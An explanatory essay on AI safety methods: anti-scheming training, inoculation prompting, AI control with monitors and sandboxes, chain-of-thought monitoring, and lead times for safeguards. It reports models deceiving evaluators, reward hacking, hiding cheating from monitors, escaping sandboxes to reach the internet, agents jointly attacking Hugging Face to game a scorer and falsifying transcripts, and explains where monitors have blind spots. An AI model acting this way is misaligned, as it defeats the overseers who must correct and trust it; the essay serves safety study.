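Two recent methods need little more than different text in post-training. One targets scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with the evaluators at Apollo Research. The researchers wrote a short set of principles and trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about them before acting. The principles forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to report violations. If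 it can't comply, it must refuse and raise the matter with people. The researchers hoped that a model which had learned the reasons for honesty would apply them in unfamiliar situations, whereas one that had only been punished for lying might learn to lie more carefully.

Other researchers independently built the tests, which covered more than 180 simulated environments. They counted covert actions, in which the model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, a roughly thirtyfold reduction. Rare but serious failures remained. On a separate set of conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%, though the two measures aren't directly comparable.

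The main doubt is whether the models became more honest or better at recognising tests. OpenAI found that the trained models showed more awareness of being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about testing from a model's written reasoning, and rarer when they inserted such thoughts. To take an invented extreme case, if a model acted covertly 13% of the time when it suspected nothing and never when it suspected a test, then suspecting a test 97% of the time would lower its measured rate to 0.4% without any change in its honesty. Nothing suggests that awareness explains the whole improvement, but we can't tell from the published rates how much of it awareness explains.

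No independent replication of the anti-scheming result seems to have appeared by late 2026, and later work has made it harder to dismiss the doubt that the model behaved better because it recognised the tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. A model that doesn't mention being tested may still behave badly when it isn't overseen. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) concerns models whose behaviour depends on whether anyone is overseeing them. By one measure, the model built for the study and its later versions mentioned being tested in at most 1% of episodes, compared with 6–23% for other models. Anthropic ran an experiment that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, and repeating it on a model with anti-scheming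 training would be a natural check.

### Inoculation prompting

The other method starts from the finding that training a model to behave badly in one way can make it behave badly in others. A model trained to write insecure code also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Reward hacking can have a similar effect, which worries developers because models often find ways to cheat on coding tasks during training.

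In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a sentence to the training prompts saying that the bad behaviour is acceptable, for example that the model may exploit flaws in the tests. The model still learns to cheat, but cheating is now consistent with being an obedient assistant, so training should be less likely to make the model untrustworthy in general. The developer leaves the sentence out when people use the model. Anthropic included the method in its November 2025 study of reward hacking and, as Dubiński and colleagues note, has used it to train its production models.

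A later paper, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), supports the basic effect. Models that learned to reward hack became more misaligned on other tests, while those trained with inoculation prompts scored about the same as models that never learned to hack. The paper also tested replacing the prompts with earlier training on documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model came to endorse this belief, even under adversarial questioning, but the belief didn't prevent the misalignment, so the permission apparently has to be present when the model cheats.

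Dubiński and colleagues found that their inoculated models looked aligned on standard tests, but prompts that resembled the inoculation sentence brought the misalignment back. Even harmless prompts of a similar form could do this, as could prompts with the opposite meaning. A coding assistant in ordinary use receives many prompts like those from its training, so this could happen without an attacker. The effect was smaller but didn't disappear when the researchers trained a model on its own outputs or included written reasoning, both of which are closer to Anthropic's practice. They trained their models to imitate examples, whereas production training uses rewards, so their results don't show how often this would happen in a real product. They still consider the method potentially useful. A developer can add the inoculation sentence in minutes, but then needs to test the model with many variations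 of it, which takes longer.

### Can alignment make misuse easier?

A perfectly obedient model would be very useful to an extortionist. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many alignment methods reduce the danger of an AI system acting against people but increase the danger of people using it against one another. A long criminal plan requires a system that reliably pursues its user's goals, and alignment research helps to make such systems.

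They apply the argument to three kinds of method:

- Learning from feedback, including human ratings, a simpler variant called direct preference optimisation, and ratings by an AI system that follows written principles. These methods make models more helpful and accurate, and a hostile developer can use them to train in different goals.
- Representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by inserting patterns into its internal state. The same technique can make a model more honest or less so. It requires access to the model's internals, so the danger comes mainly from developers and from anyone who steals the weights.
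- Corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction. Whoever gains control of a corrigible system can "correct" it towards a harmful goal.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung largely exempt work on robustness, because it makes a model's behaviour more stable without determining what that behaviour is. A robust model that had learned to refuse dangerous requests would be harder to misuse, but if it had learned a bad goal, it would also be harder to correct. By the same reasoning, debate belongs with learning from feedback, since a malicious developer could supply a judge that rewards malicious work. Having a model ask permission before an irreversible action offers no protection if the person who grants it is the criminal.

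The argument probably overstates how much misuse depends on safety research. Customers pay for models that follow instructions, so companies would develop much of this control anyway. Training from feedback also teaches models to refuse. The argument is strongest for open-weight models and stolen copies, because a criminal can remove their refusals through further training and keep them helpful.

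## What limits the harm if a trained model is misaligned anyway?

A developer can use all of these training methods and still end up with a misaligned model. Shah and colleagues therefore plan a second line of defence, which researchers often call AI control, to prevent severe harm if that happens. They take much of it from computer security and treat the model as an "untrusted insider", like an employee who might be working against the company. In June 2026 DeepMind published a roadmap for its own AI agents. According to Kahn (2026) in *Google DeepMind has a plan to protect itself*, the roadmap accepts that alignment may never be fully solved and surrounds the agents with layers of security.

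### Treating the model like a new employee

Suppose a company hires a programmer without knowing whether she is honest. It can let her start work and still limit the harm she could do. It can give her access to the code she will work on but not to the payroll, have her test changes on a copy of the system, keep a record of what she does, and ask a colleague to review her work before customers use it.

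A developer can set permissions that determine which files, tools and networks an AI agent can use. An agent that makes training code run faster, for example, doesn't need to read the company's emails or copy model weights. Permissions work even if nobody notices that the agent is misaligned, because it can't leak a file it can't open. But they also make the agent less useful, since an agent without internet access can't look anything up online.

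Isolation means running the agent in a sealed workspace, or sandbox, so that its actions don't affect anything outside. If it deletes a database there, it destroys only a copy. Logging records the agent's actions. A separate system has to keep the log, because a dishonest agent could otherwise edit it.

Somebody or something then has to check the log, usually a monitor (often another AI model) that can stop the agent or call a person. The developer needs better reasons to trust the monitor than it has to trust the agent. Shah told Wiblin that the most useful outside research for his team had probably been work by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that distinguished trusted from untrusted models in this way.

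Unlike an ordinary employer, a developer can often read an agent's reasoning, and it can put the agent back in an earlier situation to test whether a new safeguard would have stopped it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a replay. The company had paused internal use of a model that kept working around its restrictions during long tasks. When staff recreated some of those tasks with new safeguards in place, these caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity.

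The developer is worse off in another way. An employer can usually count on most staff being honest and on somebody reporting a colleague who isn't. But a thousand copies of one model have all had the same training, so if one would steal, the others might too.

### An illustration of two-stage checking

Agents produce far more actions than people can read, so most of the checking has to be automatic. In a hypothetical example, a company's agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A cheap monitor reads every action and flags 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. A stronger, more expensive monitor reads only the flagged actions, and flags 90% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the harmless ones among them. People review what the stronger monitor flags.

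| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Taken by agents in a day | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the cheap monitor | 95 | 99,999 |
| Flagged by the stronger monitor and sent to people | 85.5 | 100 |

People therefore review about 186 cases a day, and nearly half of them are real. At five minutes a case, this takes two people. Without the stronger monitor, they would have to review about 100,000 cases a day, which would take more than a thousand people.

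Each day, five harmful actions get past the weaker monitor and another 9.5 get past the stronger one, so about 14 or 15 get through even if the reviewers never make a mistake. How much this matters depends on the agents' permissions, since a single theft of the model's weights could be a disaster, while 14 deleted files in a sandbox would be a nuisance.

Now suppose the two monitors' misses overlap. The stronger monitor would miss 10 of the day's 100 harmful actions if it read them all, and these include the five that the cheap monitor misses. Only those 10 get through, fewer than before. As in Anthropic's cascade, an action is stopped only if both monitors flag it, so the fewest get through when their misses overlap the most.

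The overlap in failures is a problem when the developer wants one monitor to back up the other. Suppose both monitors read everything and people review whatever either one flags. If the failures were independent, one harmful action would slip through every two days (100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 a day). If the failures overlap completely, five slip through every day, ten times as many. People would have to review about 110,000 cases a day either way, so with complete overlap the developer would pay a great deal for a backup that catches no harmful actions the other monitor misses.

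Shared blind spots are also dangerous when a harmful plan takes several steps. In the original example, the monitors miss 14.5% of harmful actions. If the misses are random, a plan with five such steps escapes notice about 0.006% of the time (0.145⁵). But if all five steps are of a kind that the monitors always miss, the plan escapes notice every time. A monitor's average test score could be the same in both cases. Random samples of unflagged actions would rarely include a missed harmful one, so the developer has to test the monitors, like the judge in a debate, on many kinds of invented examples.

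The arithmetic also treats each action as harmful or harmless on its own. OpenAI found that in long-running tasks, each step could look acceptable even though the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. So it added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it.

OpenAI's current system has several stages, like the one in the example. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes probes, like those Anthropic uses against misuse, that run at every word or word fragment a model produces. The probes pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look at the agent's actions and any reasoning they can read. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Anthropic's system adds about 1%, though it looks for a much narrower range of harms.

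### Why readable reasoning helps

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor that sees only actions might see an agent open a settings file, which could be harmless. The chain of thought might show that the agent is looking for a way to switch off a test it can't pass, so a monitor that reads it can step in before the agent does any damage.

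Reading a model's chain of thought is close to an ideal anytime measure. The model produces the text anyway, another language model can read it, and nobody has to understand the network's internal workings. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) recommended that developers invest in this method alongside their existing ones, although it misses some misbehaviour. Shah and Dragan, who both contributed to that paper, argued for it again in *The case for reasoning transparency*, a September 2026 essay for the DeepMind Institute, a platform that researchers at Google and DeepMind started. They describe the chain of thought as a window for spotting scheming and deception, and want developers to strive to keep it open.

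Monitoring a model's written reasoning can fail because the model may not write down what it is really doing. The best argument for the method is that hard problems are difficult to solve without writing down intermediate steps. Most people can multiply 7 by 8 in their heads but need paper for 7,364 by 8,291. If a model similarly can't work out a complicated plan without writing it down, a monitor has a chance to read the plan. A model can carry out a simple harmful act without such notes, so the method is best suited to the long, difficult schemes that worry Shah and colleagues most.

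### Why not train the model against its monitor?

A developer that catches a model planning to cheat can penalise such plans in training. Shah and colleagues advise caution about doing so, because a model can learn to hide bad behaviour from a monitor just as it can from a judge used in training.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model cheats on 20% of its tasks and the monitor spots the intention to cheat in 90% of those cases, so it flags 18% of tasks. The developer penalises the model for every flag, and after some training the monitor flags only 1% of tasks. If the monitor still spots 90% of the cheating, the model now cheats on about 1.1% of tasks. But the model might still be cheating on 20% of tasks and mentioning it so rarely that the monitor spots only 5% of the cases. The developer would see the same 1% flag rate either way, but in the second case the training would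 have ruined the monitor.

The developer can still learn from the flags without using them as penalties. For example, if a model cheats mostly on tasks that turn out to be impossible, the developer can repair or remove those tasks. This is slower than adding a penalty, so a company in a hurry will be tempted to penalize the model instead.

### How long will models' reasoning stay readable?

A developer could lose the ability to monitor a model's reasoning even if it never penalises that reasoning. The model might become able to solve hard problems without writing anything down, or learn to control what it writes and keep suspicious thoughts out. OpenAI has studied both possibilities. In March 2026, its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little control over their written reasoning.

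OpenAI's later paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, was less reassuring. It found that models can do more without written reasoning as they get better at predicting text in pretraining, and that some changes to network design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, can give it more control over its written reasoning, as can training on data that other models produced. The researchers call their measures of these abilities imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. This is compatible with the March result, since control can be low and still be rising. OpenAI calls monitorability a "core pillar" of its safety cases, so it has a strong interest in the answer.

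GPT-6 Astra made the question urgent. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that AI safety researchers thought the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) attributed this kind of change to recurrent depth, a technique in which a network runs the same layers several times before producing its next word, so it can do more work between words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who contributed to the 2025 paper, has warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

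In his December 2025 interview with Wiblin, Shah's median estimate was that monitoring the chain of thought would keep working for about four to five more years, while many others feared it would break down within a year or two. That was nine months before Astra's release, and the evidence since then mostly favours the more pessimistic view. In early December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that several of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening in AISI's tests of unreleased models. Because AISI is a government body, this evidence doesn't come from a company judging its own product.

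Chain-of-thought monitoring will probably become less effective gradually. It may fail on tasks that a model can do without writing out its reasoning while still working on longer ones, and the rate of decline depends partly on what developers choose to build. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect monitoring. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, recommended standard published tests of how readable and faithful each model's reasoning is. Constantin notes that the EU's code of practice already includes a similar request, which developers answer in a report to the EU's AI Office. Even with these measures, developers have a commercial incentive to adopt designs that make models more capable but make their reasoning harder to read.

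Chain-of-thought monitoring would still be useful if it worked for only a few more years. According to an online summary of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, it might not work for superintelligence, even one that reasoned in English, but the hope is that researchers will use the extra time to study capable models while this is easier.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best public test of these measures is an unplanned incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating how well its agents could exploit known software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, with reduced safeguards to measure their full abilities. Some of the tasks were impossible, which the designers hadn't intended.

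Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week through a shared internal service. Many were looking for a general way to fool the program that scored the test. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the scoring worked.

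The agents' reasoning showed they knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks, so it fits Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment. Their motive was closer to cheating in an exam than to a lasting plan against people. But the scale of the attack supports the worry about identical employees, since more than half of the agents that found and used the message board joined in.

Each agent had its own sandbox, but isolation failed because all the sandboxes depended on one service that nobody had designed to keep its users apart. Checking each sandbox separately would not have revealed this, so the developer also has to check what the sandboxes share.

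Monitoring had gaps too. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had focused its monitoring on frontier training runs and on models its staff used for work, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. A cybersecurity evaluation falls outside both priorities. A monitor that followed one agent at a time might also have missed much of the danger, because the agents divided the work among themselves.

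The logs were not completely reliable either. Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would check their transcripts for cheating. This didn't stop them from cheating, but it led many of them to work on altering the evidence.

OpenAI also had an earlier warning, according to its own account, which the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 summarised in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). The shared service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and staff began treating the problem as a security incident the next day. The attack on Hugging Face began six days later. METR did not assess how OpenAI investigated the incident, so outsiders have little independent evidence about why the earlier response wasn't enough.

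Readable reasoning proved comparatively useful in the incident. METR could establish what the agents were trying to do largely because about 1,300 transcripts included their reasoning, in which they discussed the attack quite openly. A monitor reading that reasoning at the time would have had plenty of evidence of the attack. But the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents, and the investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

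### OpenAI's new containment rules

OpenAI has since rewritten its rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages, and a model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next one. 日本時事新聞 lists the main protections at each stage:

| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The company trains and tests it in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
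| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public uses it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

During research, preventing harm depends mostly on the second line of defence, because the model may not have finished its safety training. OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm at this stage. The company now trains frontier models without a connection to the internet. A sandbox limits what each model can do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a further barrier cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. OpenAI also monitors everything that frontier models produce during research.

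OpenAI's strongest models continually test these barriers. According to the company's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between isolated tasks. It is much better for OpenAI to discover these weaknesses in its own tests than through another incident, but the results also suggest that no version of the barriers will stay secure for long as models improve.

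Internal deployment is harder to protect. Staff want a model that can use the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so the company has to remove most of the isolation. OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitorability before deploying it and continues to monitor everything it produces, looking especially for attempts to send confidential data outside. But if a misaligned model passes those tests, the company relies heavily on its monitors.

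A smaller incident on 20 September was an early test of the new approach. A model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet and ask an outside chatbot questions. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Defence in depth worked as intended, in that one layer caught another's failure, but the response was slow. It took 2.5 hours to stop the job, and the company then paused its most advanced training while it looked for the cause.

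OpenAI has addressed this delay with a central system for tracking and stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it. It works through the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on researchers writing a stop function into their programs. If Control Room itself fails, the models' output stops too, so an attack or fault that disabled it would halt the research instead of leaving it unsupervised.

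A halt that takes 35 seconds is fast for people, but agents can do a lot in that time. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem. If each took one action every five seconds, they would take 70,000 actions before the halt took effect.

The 35 seconds also start only when a person or an automatic rule decides to stop the job. If most of the 2.5 hours in September were spent deciding what to do, a faster switch alone would have saved little time. A job now stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For other likely breaches of a critical security boundary, the rules OpenAI announced in August give staff 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. An agent acting every five seconds could take another 360 actions in those 30 minutes.

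## How much notice does each measure need, and what should trigger it?

OpenAI can halt a research job in 35 seconds because it had already built a system to do so. Other safety measures also usually take much longer to build than to adjust later, so a developer that plans around the adjustment time will start too late.

### Filters and account rules

The best figures on lead times concern filters outside the model, such as classifiers. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company can train a new classifier against a jailbreak in 30–40 minutes and evaluate it in another one to two hours, though deploying it sometimes takes days. Anthropic tested this approach on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. It trained a classifier on variations of the older half and tried it on the newer half, where the share of successful attacks fell from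 11% to 0.53%. But the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests, with false alarms rising from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of advanced biology questions.

Anthropic expected to deal with many jailbreaks in one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, but attacks that exposed a basic weakness in the design could take weeks or months to address. Whether ten days is fast enough depends on how long the attacker needs the jailbreak to work. Anthropic assumes that an amateur trying to build a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so losing a jailbreak after ten days would interrupt the work. It is less sure about someone who gets a complete plan out of the model in a few days and then carries it out alone.

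The company also predicted that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Limiting availability to one day in ten would be demanding, because if each jailbreak took five days to fix, a new one could appear at most once every 50 days.

Account rules can be even quicker, since suspending a user or withholding a model takes almost no time. Vetting takes longer because people have to do it. When customers need a model without the classifiers, Anthropic manually checks whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it follows Anthropic's policies and how well it protects its own systems. If a customer misuses the exemption, Anthropic can turn the classifiers back on. But a company that restricts a popular ability before it has enough people to process applications will shut out many legitimate users, which gives it a reason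 to postpone the restriction.

### Why changing the model is slow

In a December 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Shah explained why changing a model is difficult. DeepMind has to produce a single set of weights, running on a single serving system, that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, such as following instructions, behaving safely, responding quickly and speaking many languages. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly make the model worse at something else.

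Suppose, for illustration, that a change to post-training has a 1% chance of damaging each of a hundred requirements, independently. The chance that it damages at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the team has to try a different version each time something breaks, it will need about 2.7 attempts on average. If each round of training and testing takes two weeks, the fix will take more than five weeks on average instead of two.

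Wiblin asked whether such a fragile process made it hard to respond to new safety problems in real time, and Shah agreed that it did to some extent. When DeepMind finds a problem in a model that people are already using, it mostly leaves the weights alone and adjusts the filters, which it can aim at particular prompts. He added that filters can't solve everything. A filter might block instructions for growing a pathogen, for example, but it can't give a misaligned model better goals.

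A change to pretraining has to wait for the next model, so it is slower still, and harder to reverse if the developer is wrong. Shah recalled that two or three years earlier, people had wanted to add more alignment research to the pretraining data so that models would be better at helping with it. Opinion has since moved towards removing that material, partly because it could teach a model how to evade the safeguards. A company that had acted early on the old advice would have needed another pretraining run to undo it.

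### Security for the weights

Anthropic published plans for stronger protections in October 2024, when its teams were already building them, and switched them on in May 2025. The work therefore took at least seven months, even though many of the planned security measures were already in place at the start.

The package, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), included more than 100 new security controls, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anyone who wants access to the weights needs a stated reason and a second person's approval, in addition to the usual security key. Staff computers run only approved software. Changes to sensitive code need extra review.

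Anthropic's least conventional control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold a model's weights. Because the weights are so large, the limit makes them slow to steal. If they take up two terabytes, a thief with a connection that carries one gigabyte a second could copy them in about 33 minutes. A limit of one megabyte a second would stretch the theft to 23 days and give the company a good chance of noticing. A company needs time to set such a limit, because it has to know about every legitimate flow of data out of those systems. In 2025, Anthropic described its controls as preliminary and hoped to tighten them.

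Even then, Anthropic had designed the protections to stop theft by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not by the most capable state attackers. On 14 May 2025, about a week before the launch, it also amended its policy to exclude all "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have access to the systems that process the weights or can request it. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and the timing doesn't prove that the company was short of time. But a developer that starts preparing late can meet its deadline by lowering its requirements.

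Protection against states will take longer. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it cited a study in which the research organisation RAND judged robust protection against states "currently not possible" and said it would require help from national security agencies.

| Measure | Time to build | Time to adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Filters outside the model | At least seven months for Anthropic's first full system | Hours to ten days, or months if the design is at fault |
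| Account and access rules | None to withhold a model; probably months for a vetting scheme | Minutes for one account |
| Post-training changes | Probably weeks to months | Probably weeks, because of retesting |
| Security for the weights | At least seven months; probably years against states | Depends on the control |

The entries marked "probably" are rough estimates. The estimate for post-training is the weakest, because Shah said only that such changes take "quite a long time".

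### Is the delay a matter of engineering or willingness?

Shah told Wiblin that his team has plenty of ideas and mostly knows what it needs to do. The bottleneck is getting those ideas into Gemini without harming anything else. Over the previous year or two, the team had therefore come to need more people who would do the obvious thing and finish it, and relatively fewer who wanted to find the best method and write a paper about it.

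When DeepMind announced its 2025 safety paper on the Alignment Forum, one commenter welcomed the plan but thought safety at DeepMind depended less on good plans from the safety team than on whether the company's leaders would accept moderately costly measures. The commenter later said the same of Anthropic.

These explanations overlap more than they seem to. Shah said that DeepMind can make only a few safety changes at a time, but that number depends partly on how many engineers the company assigns to the work and how long it is willing to delay a launch. He described launch schedules as "really quite important" and said that safety staff can push back, within limits, when they need more time for tests. His team can recommend against releasing a model, but senior executives decide. This suggests that even if the engineering problem is real, a company's leaders can make it easier or harder.

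Shah advised outsiders to treat AI companies as if they were apathetic rather than hostile. People who want a measure adopted should specify exactly what the company has to do and show that it won't damage the other requirements. That would shorten the engineering work, but it doesn't help much with a measure that makes the product slower or more expensive. For those measures, it would be better for the leaders to agree to the slowdown or expense before a warning arrives, when no launch depends on their decision.

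### Capability thresholds and early warnings

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says stronger measures must be in place. If the developer doesn't discover that a model has reached the threshold until it tests the finished product, any measure with a long lead time will be late. The test therefore has to trigger a warning at a lower level of ability, and the gap between that level and the threshold is called the safety buffer.

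DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". A September 2025 version added one for harmful manipulation of people. Shah said the framework had relied on a safety buffer from the beginning. If last month's model scored below the warning level, and progress is fairly smooth, a new model is unlikely to have crossed the whole buffer since. He therefore thinks evaluators don't need to repeat every dangerous-ability test before each release, which would pressure them to make the tests quick. He also thinks testing only before public release is too late for misalignment, because a misaligned model could more easily cause trouble inside the company, where it has more permissions.

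Anthropic tried to specify the buffer numerically in its first policy, from 2023. It used "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. The company would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and set the warning level at about a sixth of the danger level. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of the warning level in one test and have four times the effective compute by the next. Its effective compute could then grow only another 1.5 times (6 ÷ 4) before the model became dangerous.

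How long a buffer lasts depends on the pace of progress. At the growth rates that Shah and colleagues cite for computing power and algorithms, effective compute grows about 11-fold a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts almost nine months, but a 1.5-fold buffer lasts only two. Two months is enough time to improve a filter, but not to build a set of protections like ASL-3.

The calculation also requires tests precise enough to locate the warning level. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that its techniques could not give confident predictions about the buffer. In one area it had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

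The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, sets four thresholds:

- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon capable of causing a catastrophe.
- AI that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind.
- AI that people rely on heavily in sensitive work, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results later.
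- AI that automates or dramatically accelerates research in fields such as weapons development, energy or AI itself.

The policy says that Anthropic can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so much depends on judgement. In February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out had become harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already partly avoided this problem by deciding to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That comparison is easier to make than judging whether a model has crossed a disputed threshold.

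OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two main levels. Models rated "High" need sufficient safeguards before release, and models rated "Critical" also need them during development. Safeguards for a Critical model therefore have to be working before the company finishes training it, so a developer that waits for tests of the finished model will be too late.

### A worked example with an invented danger level

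The following example uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the best score had been rising by 14 points a year. It assumes, for illustration, that some danger begins at a known score. Nobody has identified such a score, and an index of general ability could miss a sudden improvement in hacking or biology.

If progress is 14 points a year, the developer has to start a measure with a nine-month lead time 14 × 0.75 = 10.5 points before the danger level. If progress doubles to 28 points a year, the developer has to start it 21 points before.

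| Lead time | Points of warning at 14 a year | Points of warning at 28 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Three months | 3.5 | 7 |
| Nine months | 10.5 | 21 |
| Two years | 28 | 56 |

The developer also needs a margin for measurement error. Without one, it would start late about half the time, since a test is as likely to underestimate a model as to overestimate it. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, a margin of 3.3 points reduces the chance of starting late to 5%.

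Suppose the danger level is 190. With the margin, the developer should start at about 176 if progress continues at the old pace, and at about 166 if it doubles. The best score in November 2026 was 174, so at the old pace the developer would have nearly two months left to decide. If the pace had doubled, it should have started more than three months earlier. Starting in November would be too late, because models would reach 190 in about seven months, two months before the measure was ready.

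Progress could also speed up after the work starts. If the developer begins 10.5 points early, with no margin, and the pace doubles three months later, the danger arrives after six months instead of nine, because models cover 3.5 points in the first three months and the other 7 in the next three. A developer should therefore plan for the fastest pace it considers reasonably likely, even though this will sometimes mean paying for a measure months before anybody needs it.

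Slower progress would give every measure more time. At 7 points a year, the nine-month measure would need only 5.25 points of warning. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry in September to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, May 2025

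Anthropic's decision to activate its ASL-3 safeguards is the best-documented case of a developer acting before it had proof that a measure was needed. The threshold for these safeguards was a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be sufficiently far below that threshold, but the model had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. The company therefore decided to give its next, most advanced model stronger protection, even if it had not established that the model needed it.

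That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and its answers worried expert testers more. Some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. None of this proved that the model would make an amateur much more dangerous, and Anthropic was still investigating that question when it released the model.

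The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were sufficiently far from the threshold or if the stronger protections were in place, so uncertainty was enough to require the protections. This is a sensible trigger because, as Anthropic observed, determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to the threshold. If a developer waits for proof before adding protections, the delay will therefore be longest when there is little time left to add them.

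The measures were the classifiers, a system for detecting and fixing jailbreaks, vetting for exempt customers, and the new security controls. To limit the burden, the first classifiers screened only for help with biological weapons. Anthropic described the extra computing as "moderate", and the classifiers would still block some legitimate users' requests. About 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, at the low end of the 5–10% its standard had anticipated, though the company would have needed many of them anyway.

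Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. This makes the decision to apply them easier to defend, because the company could turn off an unnecessary classifier but could not take back what the model had already explained to an attacker.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In its launch announcement, the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was taking a precautionary approach.

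Like Anthropic, OpenAI had seen warning signs in earlier models. It reported in the first half of 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, and in June it said it expected future models to reach the High level. So when ChatGPT agent was ready, the company had been preparing for several months.

The company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests on subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses. It continuously ran classifiers and a monitor that reasoned about suspicious conversations, and it had procedures for acting against users who broke the rules. All of these measures fit the existing pipeline.

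The drawbacks are harder to establish than in Anthropic's case. Continuous monitoring uses extra computing power, and stricter refusals frustrate some biologists. An agent also creates work that a chatbot does not, because it can find a paper, read it and act on it without asking the user at each step. But OpenAI could release the product without first determining how dangerous it was, which might have taken much longer than preparing the safeguards.

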